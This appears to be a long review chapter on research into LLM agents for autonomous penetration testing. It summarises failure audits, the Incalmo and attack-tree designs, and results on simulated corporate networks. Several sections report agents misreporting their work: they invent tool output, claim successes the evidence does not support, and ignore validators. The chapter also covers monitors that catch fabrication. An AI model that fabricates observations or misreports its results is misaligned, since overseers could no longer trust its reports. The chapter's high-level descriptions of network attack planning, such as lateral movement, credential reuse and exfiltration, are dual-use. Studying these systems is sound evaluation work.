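*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, from February 2026, tried to separate problems with tools from problems with planning. It tested five open-source systems: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. Each ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web security challenges, the PentestGPT benchmark has 13 practice machines, and GOAD is the five-machine Windows network described earlier. With GPT-5, the systems completed between 40% and 49% of the XBOW challenges, and none took over more than two of the GOAD machines.

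The researchers selected 200 trajectories from failed attempts, 40 from each system. Two of them read the trajectories independently, developing categories as they read, then settled disagreements by discussion. They divided the failures into two types. In a Type A failure, or capability gap, the agent describes the right approach but can't carry it out, because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. In a Type B failure, or complexity barrier, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same session but loses track of the task.

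| Type | Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: capability gap | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| A: capability gap | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B: complexity barrier | Context forgetting | 18% |
| B: complexity barrier | Premature commitment | 16% |
| B: complexity barrier | Exploration imbalance | 12% |
| B: complexity barrier | Broken chain of steps | 12% |

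Capability gaps account for 42% of the failures and complexity barriers for 58%. In context forgetting, the agent finds something useful, such as a password, but no longer has it when needed. It then has to find the password again or fails to log in. An agent with an exploration imbalance keeps gathering information and never acts on it. In a broken chain, the agent completes individual stages of an attack but loses the information it needs to connect them.

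Premature commitment means pursuing one line of attack too early and missing an easier one. On a practice machine called Falafel, PentestGPT extracted password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from a database and tried to recover the original passwords. After 47 failed attempts with various word lists and rules, it still had not reconsidered the format of the administrator's hash, which pointed to a way past the login that needed no password cracking. Across the 13 practice machines, PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps down one path before switching to another, and it switched successfully only 0.4 times per machine.

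The Falafel run also shows how much the results depend on whether runs or commands are counted. It is one failed run in an audit of trajectories, but the rule that Singer and colleagues used would count each of its 47 cracking attempts separately, and all of them would be irrelevant if the reference solution contained no password cracking. A single bad decision can therefore account for a large share of the irrelevant commands in a log. The 58% of runs with complexity barriers and the 47% to 90% of commands that were irrelevant also measure different things, because the first is a share of runs and the second is a share of commands.

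The study also assigned each run only one main cause, although several often work together. It attributes the later part of the Falafel failure to a degraded context, so forgetting contributed to what looks like stubbornness. If an agent misreads a scan and then follows a false lead, a reader could classify the failure as a capability gap or as premature commitment, depending on which error they consider decisive. The two researchers resolved such cases by agreement, but another pair could classify them differently.

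The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. Context forgetting accounts for 36 of the 200 runs, while exploration imbalance and broken chains account for 24 each. If the 200 runs were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for each of these causes and about 7 points for the overall split. Those margins are small enough to show that no single planning problem dominates, but too large to rank the four reliably.

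### Longer tasks fail differently

The balance between the two types of failure changes with the length of the task. XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps, and 68% of failures on them were capability gaps. A successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps across several machines, and 79% of failures on it were complexity barriers. Some of this change follows from the tasks themselves, because a long attack gives an agent more opportunities than a one-stage challenge to lose information, such as a password found earlier, or to choose the wrong branch.

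However, the benchmarks differ in more than length. XBOW tests agents on web applications, while GOAD requires them to work with Windows accounts and permissions across a network. A stronger test would vary the number of steps while keeping the techniques the same.

The overall split of 42% to 58% depends on this mixture. Tools would look like the main problem in a sample of only XBOW failures, and planning would in a sample of only GOAD failures. XBOW contains far more tasks than the other two benchmarks together, so capability gaps would have been the majority in a sample proportional to the number of tasks. The figures for each benchmark are more useful than the total because a reader can use those from the benchmark closest to the network in question, which is GOAD for attacks on a company's internal network.

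*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* includes one check on its classification of capability gaps. The researchers gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked, which raised its completion rate on XBOW from 27% to 38%. The 11-point gain corresponds to only about 15% of the challenges PentestGPT had been failing (73% of the total), far below the 68% of XBOW failures that the study classes as capability gaps. The two figures needn't match, because documentation can't supply a missing tool and the 68% covers all five systems. Still, the check confirms only that some of these failures are easy to fix, not that most of them are.

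The study traces the complexity barriers to one weakness, agents' inability to judge how difficult a path will be while they are on it. An agent that can't tell whether success is 3 steps away or 30 doesn't know when to give up. This would explain why some agents commit too early and others never commit. But the trajectories only show that agents persisted or delayed, and other explanations fit this behaviour. For example, a model might recognise that a path is going badly but continue because it was prompted to finish each task before starting another. Researchers would have to change the agent and observe the effect to tell these explanations apart.

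The audit sampled only failed runs, which further limits its conclusions. Context forgetting was the main cause of 18% of the failures, but the audit doesn't show how often agents forget in runs that succeed. If successful agents lose passwords just as often but find them again, they differ from failed agents mainly in how they recover. The same limit applies to premature commitment, since an agent that commits early to the right path will finish quickly and never enter the sample. The audit by Singer and colleagues had a related problem, because its agents succeeded so rarely that there were almost no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

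### Newer models on the same network

Newer models have since overtaken those in both audits. Anthropic repeated the Equifax-inspired attack with Sonnet 4.5, which had only an ordinary shell and standard tools and succeeded in two of five trials. The model scanned the target network, identified the web application from the results, recalled a well-known flaw in that software and wrote its own exploit. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes an account of the test in which the model wrote the exploit without looking the flaw up or revising its code.

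Sonnet 4.5 got past the point where a misconfigured vulnerability scan had misled earlier agents, but it relied largely on memory of a flaw that has been public since 2017. Memory would be less useful against a password file in an unusual place or a configuration error specific to one company, which an agent can find only by searching the network. Without the Incalmo tools, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks that Anthropic tested, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

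Models also differ in how readily they abandon a failing approach. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach when an attempt failed. By April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. Neither audit includes a model that capable, so their percentages can't show how many commands such a model would waste.

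## What trajectory audits show about feedback, recovery and false success

The audits in the previous section started with failed runs. Yu and colleagues, who devised the milestone measure Effective Progress, also checked runs that agents reported as successes. In their November 2026 study, three systems claimed to have completed the task in 132 of 360 runs. The researchers read every trajectory and accepted 69 of those claims.

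### 360 attacks on known flaws

Each of the 20 tasks used a publicly known flaw from 2014 to 2023, usually in web software. The agent received the target, the flaw's official identifier and an objective, such as returning the contents of a particular file. It didn't have to find its way through a network or decide which flaw to exploit, so the tasks left out much of the searching that filled the logs in the Incalmo project's audit.

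PentestGPT suggested operations for a person to run, as in its original study, while PentestAgent ran its own shell commands. EnIGMA, a system for capture-the-flag puzzles, gave the model interactive tools that stay open between commands. Yu and colleagues paired each system with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and ran every pair three times on every task.

| System | Model | Valid successes in 60 runs | Tasks solved at least once, of 20 | Average Effective Progress |
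|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| PentestGPT | GPT-5.1 | 15 | 7 | 0.57 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 5 | 0.47 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5.1 | 19 | 10 | 0.60 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-4.1 | 13 | 9 | 0.44 |
| EnIGMA | GPT-5.1 | 12 | 9 | 0.43 |

The stronger model more than tripled the number of valid successes for PentestGPT and PentestAgent but did not increase it for EnIGMA. Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA's interactive tools make it easier for a weaker model to turn its plans into commands, which would explain the system's lead with GPT-4.1. The same tools may let an agent keep repairing an attack on the wrong part of the target. But the systems also differ in their prompts, memory and planning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools.

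The 63 rejected claims include answers the agent guessed, results it reached without exploiting the designated flaw, and claims based on weak evidence. Some of the rejected runs may therefore have achieved something.

A correct answer doesn't prove that an attack took place, so it is important to check how the agent got it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between a fixed set of capture-the-flag puzzles and live competitions that identified 71 cases of memorised answers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces each captured string back through the trajectory. If a string first appears in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the model recalled, guessed or derived it, or found it leaked.

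### Where the failed runs stalled

For each of the 291 failed runs, Yu and colleagues identified the phase in which the main obstacle arose. If an agent chose the wrong web page and then sent it a series of useless exploits, they attributed the failure to the choice of page.

| Phase | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and its services | 6.2% |
| Confirming the attack surface (the page or service through which the flaw can be reached) | 39.2% |
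| Meeting preconditions, such as logging in | 15.8% |
| Triggering the exploit | 35.1% |
| Extracting and verifying the result | 3.8% |

Few runs stalled at the start, partly because the agent already had the target. Few stalled at the end either, so agents that got an exploit to work usually collected the evidence. Agents struggled most to adapt general knowledge of a flaw to a particular installation. *Reveree* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reverse engineering, where an agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. In 852 failed runs, many of them with newer models, agents typically recovered the program's overall structure but couldn't understand the details they needed for the answer.

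Yu and colleagues then labelled the causes of each failure. They allowed several labels per run, unlike the researchers who sorted 200 failed runs by a single main cause.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure construction | Had roughly the right flaw in mind but couldn't build a working attack | 80.8% |
| Repeated mistakes | Retried something that had already failed in the same run | 66.7% |
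| Wrong assumptions about the environment | Relied on a program, file or library that wasn't there | 56.4% |
| Path drift | Spent its effort on irrelevant or unpromising branches | 56.0% |
| False verification | Treated weak or unrelated evidence as success | 49.8% |
| Misplaced vulnerability | Looked for the flaw in the wrong program, page or function | 42.6% |
| Tool misuse | Chose a relevant tool but used it incorrectly | 39.9% |
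| Repetition across runs | Made the same mistake in separate runs of the task | 35.7% |
| Missing final evidence | Partly succeeded but couldn't produce the required result | 7.9% |

The shares add up to about 436%, so the average failed run had more than four labelled causes. Removing the most common cause, which appeared in 80.8% of failures, would not have made all those runs succeed, because most had other problems too. The figures also depend on human judgement. Two annotators independently labelled a trial sample of 60 runs, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 for misplaced vulnerabilities but only 0.59 for procedure construction and 0.57 for assumptions about the environment, so the most common cause was one of the hardest to label consistently.

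The label for repetition across runs should be interpreted differently from the others, because Yu and colleagues ran each task three times independently. An agent that made the same mistake in the second and third runs wasn't necessarily ignoring earlier feedback, though the researchers treat such repetition partly as a weakness of memory. The repeated mistakes show that the model's errors are often systematic, which limits what an attacker gains by starting again.

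### A false start and a false success

In one task, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 had to exploit a flaw in Zabbix, a program for monitoring computer networks. The model wrongly recalled that the flaw's identifier belonged to phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases, and tried one possible phpMyAdmin address after another. This mistake came before any attempt to build an exploit, and better commands would not have corrected it. The agent needed to check which program the target was running and abandon its recollection if the target was running something else.

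PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 made a different mistake on WebLogic, a server for business applications. The task was to run a command on the server and return its output. The agent sent its exploit and received a general server error with no command output. Later, it treated the extraction as finished and continued as if it could already run commands on the server.

The second mistake is easier to make in an attack than in ordinary software work, because an attacker often wants to make a program misbehave, so an error may be a sign of partial success. The error was a good reason to run another test, but it didn't show that the command had run.

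False verification of this kind was more common than false claims at the end of a run. The label applies to about 145 failed runs, while only 63 ended in a claim that Yu and colleagues rejected. In at least 82 runs, the agent accepted bad evidence at some point but did not report a completed task. A count of false final claims would miss these runs, even though the mistaken belief could affect every later action.

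### Feedback that doesn't change the plan

Agents also repeated mistakes when the feedback was clear. In another EnIGMA run with GPT-4.1, the agent tried to edit a script and received a message that the edit had not been applied and an instruction not to repeat it. The agent tried the same edit again later in the run.

Repetition and path drift often occurred together. Yu and colleagues found both in 122 of the 291 failed runs, and 74.8% of the runs with drift also had repeated mistakes. They infer that an agent on an unproductive branch tends to repeat failed actions there instead of returning to a better path.

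The connection between drift and repeated mistakes is real but weaker than the 74.8% suggests, because 72 of the 128 failed runs without drift (56%) also had repeated mistakes. Part of the difference between the two rates comes from combining the three systems, since EnIGMA had high rates of both problems. If drift and repetition had been unrelated within each pairing of system and model, about 114 runs would still have shown both. The labels also don't record which problem came first. An agent may drift and then repeat itself, or it may repeat a failed action until it turns to something irrelevant.

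When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 75.9% to 39.0% for PentestAgent but rose from 51.8% to 82.2% for PentestGPT. PentestGPT also solved 11 more runs with GPT-5.1, which left a different and probably harder set of failures, so the increase doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 was more repetitive.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) tested agents on a network layout that was new to them and found that two agents based on language models repeated actions more often in the attempts they lost than in those they won. One of them used up its allowance of actions in 12 of its 13 losses, largely on commands in an invalid format. The other agent's repetition also increased with the length of the attempt, so some of the association between repetition and failure may arise because a failing agent keeps going for longer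 and has more opportunities to repeat itself.

Agents often have the evidence they need to correct an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems on general tasks. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failures. The tasks were not attacks, but the agents' failure to use feedback matches what Yu and colleagues found.

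### Three levels of help with planning

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, September 2026), from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, examined recovery more closely. In the study's system, one copy of a model planned the attack, a program ran the model's commands, and another copy, the validator, decided whether each step had succeeded. The test network imitated a company's Windows network and had no active defender.

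Both scenarios involved lateral movement. In the first, the agent started with few privileges on a workstation and had to obtain an administrator's credentials, then use them to read a protected file on another machine. An expert divided this scenario into nine subtasks. The second had ten subtasks and required the agent to move through an intermediate workstation before taking control of the network's main administrative server.

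The researchers varied how much of the plan they supplied:

- In expert-defined mode, the agent received the ordered subtasks and a test of success for each.
- In self-scaffolded mode, it received the objective and wrote its own subtasks and tests.
- In fully autonomous mode, it received the objective and whatever it could observe from its starting machine, then had to explore the network and plan as it went.

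*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, running in this system with the expert's plan, all completed the nine subtasks in the first scenario. In the second, no model completed more than six of the ten subtasks with the same kind of plan. Percentages for the other modes are hard to compare with these because each agent's score depends on how many subtasks it chose to write. An agent that splits an easy step into five parts can raise its completion rate without getting any closer to the protected file.

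### A score for unusual effort

Final results don't show how much effort went into each step. Even in a successful run with the expert's plan, one step could take nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens, as Mamun and colleagues observed. Lohrasbi and colleagues therefore compared the tokens, attempts and time that different models used on the same subtask. For each of the three quantities, they calculated how many standard deviations a model was above or below the average:

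$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the model's own figure, $\mu$ is the average across the models and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The resource score adds up the positive deviations and ignores the negative ones:

$$B=\max(0,z_{\text{tokens}})+\max(0,z_{\text{attempts}})+\max(0,z_{\text{time}})$$

Suppose a model's token use is 1.2 standard deviations above the average, its number of attempts is 0.3 below and its time is 0.5 above. Its score is $1.2+0+0.5=1.7$. The below-average number of attempts counts as zero because the score is meant to find unusually high resource use, rather than let low values offset high ones.

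The score applies only to expert-defined runs, where every model faces the same subtasks. It can help a researcher decide which part of a long log to read first, but a high score has several possible meanings. Extra attempts normally take more tokens and more time, so one difficulty can raise all three terms. The score also doesn't show how large a difference is in absolute terms. If three models use 100,000 tokens each and a fourth uses 101,000, the fourth is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average (using the population formula), the same as if it had used a million tokens.

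A low score can be misleading too. A subtask that is very resource-intensive for every model may not stand out for any of them, and the score doesn't measure whether a step succeeded. Lohrasbi and colleagues found that similar scores could have different explanations, such as a poorly chosen tool or a failure to check the environment, so they read the trajectories alongside the scores.

### Real adaptation and reworded repetition

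Lohrasbi and colleagues gave each full trajectory to a panel of five language models and asked them to judge what had limited the agent's progress and whether the agent had adapted meaningfully after failures. An agent adapts if it changes its working assumption, meets a missing precondition, gathers evidence that can distinguish between competing explanations or adopts a substantially different strategy. Changing only the syntax, tool, protocol or machine name while keeping the failed assumption counts as repetition.

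In one recurring error, agents assumed that a password for one account would also work for a different account in another part of the network. When the login failed, they tried the same credentials with another tool. The new command looked different in the log, but it could work only if the original assumption was true. To adapt, the agents would have had to test which account the password belonged to or look for another password.

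This distinction reveals wasted effort that simpler measures miss. A program that searches a log for identical commands would treat every reworded attempt as new. Applying the distinction is harder than comparing two commands, though, because someone has to infer the agent's assumption from its text and actions.

The table shows the judgments for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the four models that the researchers compared across all the settings.

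| Scenario | Planning mode | Judgments that found no meaningful adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Expert-defined | 5 of 20 |
| First | Self-scaffolded | 15 of 20 |
| First | Fully autonomous | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Expert-defined | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Self-scaffolded | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Fully autonomous | 12 of 15 |

In the first scenario, the judges found adaptation less often when agents had less help from the expert. That pattern didn't hold in the second scenario, where all 20 judgments found no adaptation even when the agent had an expert's plan. A good list of subtasks therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will respond well when one of them fails. The judges found failure to adapt less often in fully autonomous runs of the second scenario, but there were only three such runs, so this is not strong evidence of better recovery.

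The counts may partly reflect how the runs ended. Three of the four models completed every expert-defined subtask in the first scenario, which has by far the fewest judgments of no adaptation. Successful recovery makes completion more likely, but the judges also read each log to its end, and knowing that a run failed may make them quicker to dismiss a change of approach as superficial. A fairer test would show the judges only the failed action and the next few actions.

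One self-scaffolded Opus 4.5 run in the first scenario did change course. After failing to extract an administrator's credentials, the agent guessed passwords across accounts and got into the protected location. Mamun and colleagues describe what appears to be the same run, in which Opus completed 19 of the 20 subtasks it had written for itself, all except extracting the credentials. It read the protected file after 82 minutes and 582,000 tokens.

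An evaluation that required every intermediate step would record this run as a failure, even though the agent achieved its goal. The Incalmo project's irrelevance rule might classify the password guessing as wasted effort, but that guessing was how the agent recovered.

A Sonnet 4.5 run in fully autonomous mode shows the more common pattern. The agent attempted one credential task 15 times, across three versions of its approach, but the validator never received the evidence it required. The task used about 260,000 tokens, about a fifth of the run's total.

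The study by Lohrasbi and colleagues can't show how often such failures happen, because they selected the run that had made the most progress for each combination of model, scenario and mode. The typical run was probably worse. The 115 judgments in the table come from only 23 trajectories, with five judgments each, so they are not independent observations. One panel is missing because a model provider's safety filter blocked a judge's request.

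There are no human labels to check the judges' accuracy against. At least four of the five judges agreed on the main bottleneck in 12 of the 23 runs, and even strong agreement could reflect errors the models share. Each judge had to name a main bottleneck for every run, including the successful Opus run. The panel classified that run as limited by planning, which may describe its inefficient route rather than a cause of failure.

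### Validators that accept weak evidence

When a validator wrongly accepts a step, the agent continues with incorrect information about the network. Lohrasbi and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate the validators' written explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations of success scored lower than explanations of failure for caution (0.70 compared with 0.92) and for how well the evidence supported them (0.81 compared with 0.90). These ratings suggest that the validators were too optimistic when they judged a step successful.

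A validator may reach the right verdict but explain it with too much confidence, so the ratings are not error rates. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes rated its own explanations, because it was one of the models under test and each validator used the same model as the agent.

In 124 of 145 judgments across all the models, the trajectory judges said that the validator or another part of the framework had contributed to the difficulty. Some validators accepted a new file or process as proof that an operation had worked, and others accepted text that a command had merely printed. Starting a program on another computer, for example, doesn't establish that the program is running properly or that the agent can control it, so the validator needed to check for a working connection.

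Mamun and colleagues manually compared validator verdicts with the execution logs, but only for expert-defined runs, and report that the verdicts matched the intended success criteria. Those runs had the clearest criteria because an expert had written a specific test for each subtask. In their discussion of the whole study, they still describe validators as prone to rejecting real successes and accepting insufficient evidence.

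An agent can ignore a validator even when the validator is correct. In one Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on one search for credentials. The validator correctly marked the credential tasks as incomplete, but the agent proceeded as if it had privileged access and reused an old administrator password on a new machine where it was invalid. The later logins failed, and the run ended before the agent reached its objective. To prevent this, the harness would have to block later steps that rely on results the validator rejected.

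Yu and colleagues recommend that the system check for success separately from the agent's main loop. A program should search the raw output for the required evidence and call a language model only where that evidence is ambiguous. This is easiest when the objective is a known file or command result. It is harder for an intermediate step such as "find useful credentials", where it may be unclear in advance what the right answer looks like.

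### Invented observations

A validator can check an observation only if the observation is real. The 2025 EnIGMA paper reported that models sometimes wrote out the result of a tool they had not used, which it called "soliloquizing". He et al. point out that success rates can't detect this behaviour because they record only whether the agent submitted the right answer.

Text-based agents can invent command output because their models have seen many examples of commands followed by output. If the harness doesn't stop the model after it writes a command, the model can go on to write a plausible output itself. The invented output then becomes part of the history and looks like any other observation.

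*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured a closely related problem in 13 agents, most based on older models. The agents used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, they reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of trajectories. In nearly all such cases with full logs from proprietary models, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same response. The harness gave priority to the final answer and never ran the action.

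The rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of trajectories in this harness and in 93.5% with a built-in interface for tool calls. Separating actions from answers should prevent many invented observations, although it can't stop a model from misreporting a result after the tool has run.

More recent work shows that agents still invent results when tools fail, especially if the failure is unclear. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents invented a value in 0% to 1.2% of cases after an explicit server error or timeout. When the tool reported success but had withheld the value for lack of permission, they invented one in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the instructions and the harness. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents fabricated information in 35.2% of cases after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after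 an explicit refusal.

None of these experiments involved attacks, so the rates may not carry over, but the conditions they describe are common in attacks. A firewall may silently discard a request, and a server may hide part of its response. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that recorded a failed search in their own logs but gave a confident answer anyway. Some wrote a synthetic report and then analysed it as if it were a source. An attack agent that did the same could base several steps of a plan on a password or vulnerability that never existed. Anthropic has reported fabricated findings in a real intrusion campaign.

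Newer models appear to invent tool results much less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, compares models on prompts that call for a tool they don't have, such as a shell or a database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a result on 26.0% of these prompts, and Claude Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often made up both a tool call and its output, while Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool. Mythos Preview still invented results on 15.2% of the prompts, so the problem persisted in April 2026, but the prompts were designed to provoke it. An agent with a working shell would probably invent results less often.

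Checks outside the model can catch some of the remaining cases. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a separate monitoring agent reduced fabrication for every model tested. It worked best where it could confirm mechanically that a reported value was absent from the tool outputs or disagreed with a fresh calculation from the data. Gurram's simple rule-based monitor was less successful. It reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, and was generally little or no better than withholding them at random.

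Such a monitor also can't detect an agent that accurately reports the result of the wrong query. Gurram tested this by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call to a valid but incorrect value, such as a different city. Among pairs of runs in which the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly. The misconfigured vulnerability scans in the Incalmo project's audit posed the same problem.

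## Experiments that change the actions an agent can choose

An agent with a shell can run any command, and the audits show how often it runs useless ones. Alternatively, the agent can choose from a short list of high-level actions, which ordinary software translates into commands. This prevents the agent from running a scan with the wrong parameters or cleaning up its own machine. The experiments provide less complete evidence on whether the agent chooses well among the remaining actions.

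### How Incalmo divides the work

Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo in response to their audit of shell-driven agents. A language model decides what to do, and fixed programs do it. The model can choose among five types of task:

- scan a network for machines and vulnerable services
- move to another machine
- raise privileges on a machine
- search a machine for data and credentials
- copy data out of the network

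The model writes short Python functions that issue tasks or request information. One function might look up every network visible from outside and start a scan of each, so a single response can trigger many commands.

Each task goes to a task executor, a program with no language model. The executor for lateral movement looks up the target's known flaws, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. Other code converts the output into entries in a structured record of the network's machines, services, flaws and credentials. The model can query this record for facts, so it doesn't have to keep all the raw output in its context window. A second service builds an attack graph from the record and suggests which states the attacker could reach next. It uses a brute-force search, which can handle networks of a few hundred machines.

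A third service maintains control of machines the attacker has compromised. When Sonnet 4 worked through a shell, it often repeated the original exploit for every command it ran on a compromised machine, and this became less reliable as the chain of machines grew.

### A dead end in the Equifax-inspired network

*Incalmo* traces one run in which Sonnet 4 planned the attack on the Equifax-inspired network. The model first ordered a scan of the external network, which found the web servers and their flaws. It then had an executor take over one of the servers, but Incalmo couldn't use that server to get any further into the network.

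Sonnet 4 switched to the other web server. From there it followed the route described earlier, from stored credentials to the databases, and the executors copied the data out through a web server. Incalmo repeated this process for all 48 databases and finished in 54 minutes.

The model used an observation to revise its plan, which many agents in the trajectory audits failed to do. But the revision was easy because the failed path had taken only a few tasks, the result was unambiguous, and there was one obvious alternative. A shell agent in the same position would have had to decide whether the server was useless or the agent itself had mistyped something.

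### Results on 40 networks

With Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo obtained at least one target in 37 of the 40 test networks. The best shell-driven agent, using the same model, did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most 15 dollars in model fees.

This measure is lenient because one target in any of five trials counts as a success. Incalmo also did better on stricter measures. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, while the shell agent did so on none. Over the five trials combined, Incalmo collected at least half of the targets in 21 networks and all of them in 9.

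Singer and colleagues didn't report the share of irrelevant tasks in Incalmo's logs, so these results don't directly show how much waste fell. An agent that succeeds far more often within the same time limit has probably wasted less of it, but some waste remained. In one trial, Haiku 3.5, a small Claude model, lost 35 of the 75 available minutes by infecting all 15 external web servers a second time, although every task in that second round was valid and ran correctly.

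Some of the remaining failures also came from planning. In some trials, the model obtained one target and stopped, although the attack graph service could have given it more paths. The three networks on which Incalmo never succeeded required one scan from outside and another from inside. The planner didn't seem to account for how a scan's results can depend on where it is run. The executors couldn't correct this mistake because they only carry out the scans the planner requests.

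### What happens when parts are removed

Singer and colleagues then changed Incalmo one part at a time. They tested each change on the same ten networks as in their audit, except when they replaced the executors and used only three.

| Version | Networks with at least one target obtained |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Planner cannot query the network record or attack graph | 1 to 5 fewer than with the complete version |
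| 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Sonnet 3.5 replaces all the executors | 0 of 3 |
| Sonnet 3.5 replaces only the lateral movement executor | 3 of 3 |

The most informative version gave the models 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, which mirrored the library that Incalmo's executors use. The models had ready-made exploits and could still query both services, but they obtained no data. This suggests that shell agents lack more than correct syntax. A short list of actions isn't enough either, since Sonnet 4 had obtained data in two of these ten networks with an ordinary shell. The five tasks probably help because each one covers a whole stage of an attack. However, *Incalmo* gives no details of the failed runs, and the 19 actions may just have been awkward to combine.

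Removing the planner's access to the services hurt performance less, partly because the executors could still use them. The paper's example is also hard to interpret because it changes both the model and the access to services. GPT-4o mini succeeded in three networks without the services, while the larger GPT-4o succeeded in eight with them.

Model size mattered surprisingly little. Together, the smaller models with Incalmo succeeded in nine networks, while larger models with a shell succeeded in two. But smaller models weren't always more efficient. Haiku 3.5 averaged about 799,000 input tokens per attack, compared with about 269,000 for Sonnet 4.

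Each language model that replaced an executor had up to ten interactions to complete a task. A run could still succeed with one executor replaced, but not with all of them replaced, which is consistent with reliability falling when every step in a chain has to succeed. Singer and colleagues found model-driven executors promising for every task except searching a machine for data and credentials. A search may be harder to get right because an empty result, like that of a misconfigured scan, could mean either that nothing is there or that the search was done wrong.

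### A fixed list of next steps

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model's plan to a tree of 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue but lets the model write the commands. When one task is complete, a program lists the techniques that can follow, and the model picks one. A person runs the commands. The paper compares this design with PentestGPT on ten Hack The Box machines with 103 subtasks. In PentestGPT, the model writes and updates its own task tree.

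| Model | Subtasks completed with its own tree | Subtasks completed with the fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

With the fixed tree, the two weaker models gained more than 55 percentage points, while GPT-4 gained about 3. When the weaker models managed their own trees, they often rewrote them from scratch and requested the same scan again. The fixed tree handled this record-keeping for them. GPT-4 could manage its own tree, but it needed 1,334 queries across the ten machines, compared with 530 with the fixed tree. Some of the extra queries only updated the tree, so the difference doesn't directly measure wasted attack steps.

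The fixed tree couldn't make up for knowledge the models lacked. On Mantis, a hard machine, all three models completed four of the eight subtasks with the tree, the same number GPT-4 had completed without it. The tree also prevents agents from using any technique its designers left out. Nakano and colleagues expect agents with more freedom to do better in the long term as models improve at planning. They still see a use for fixed trees with small models and in tests where the agent's actions must stay within limits.

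### Preconditions and effects

A list of possible next steps doesn't guarantee that each step can work. Classical planning adds that check by stating what every action requires and what it changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Sands to Mansions*, define a planning problem as

$$(\mathcal{P},\mathcal{A},I,G)$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is a set of predicates, which are statements about the target that can be true or false. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $I$ is the initial state and $G$ is the goal. A state $s$ consists of the predicates that are true at that point. In the simplest case, where actions only add facts, an action $a$ is possible if

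$$\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s$$

and it produces the new state

$$s'=s\cup\mathrm{eff}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ contains the action's preconditions and $\mathrm{eff}(a)$ its effects. For example, a small network might have a web server and a database that the attacker can reach only through that server.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the web server | Server reachable, flaw found | Access to the web server |
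| Search the web server | Access to the web server | Database password |
| Log in to the database | Access to the web server, database password | Access to the database |
| Copy the data | Access to the database | Data obtained |

At the start, the attacker can reach the web server and has found its flaw. The planner would reject a database login because neither of its preconditions is met. The only possible action is to break into the web server. After that, the planner would still reject the login because the password is missing, so the attacker has to search the server first. The preconditions determine the order of the steps, so it doesn't have to be written by hand.

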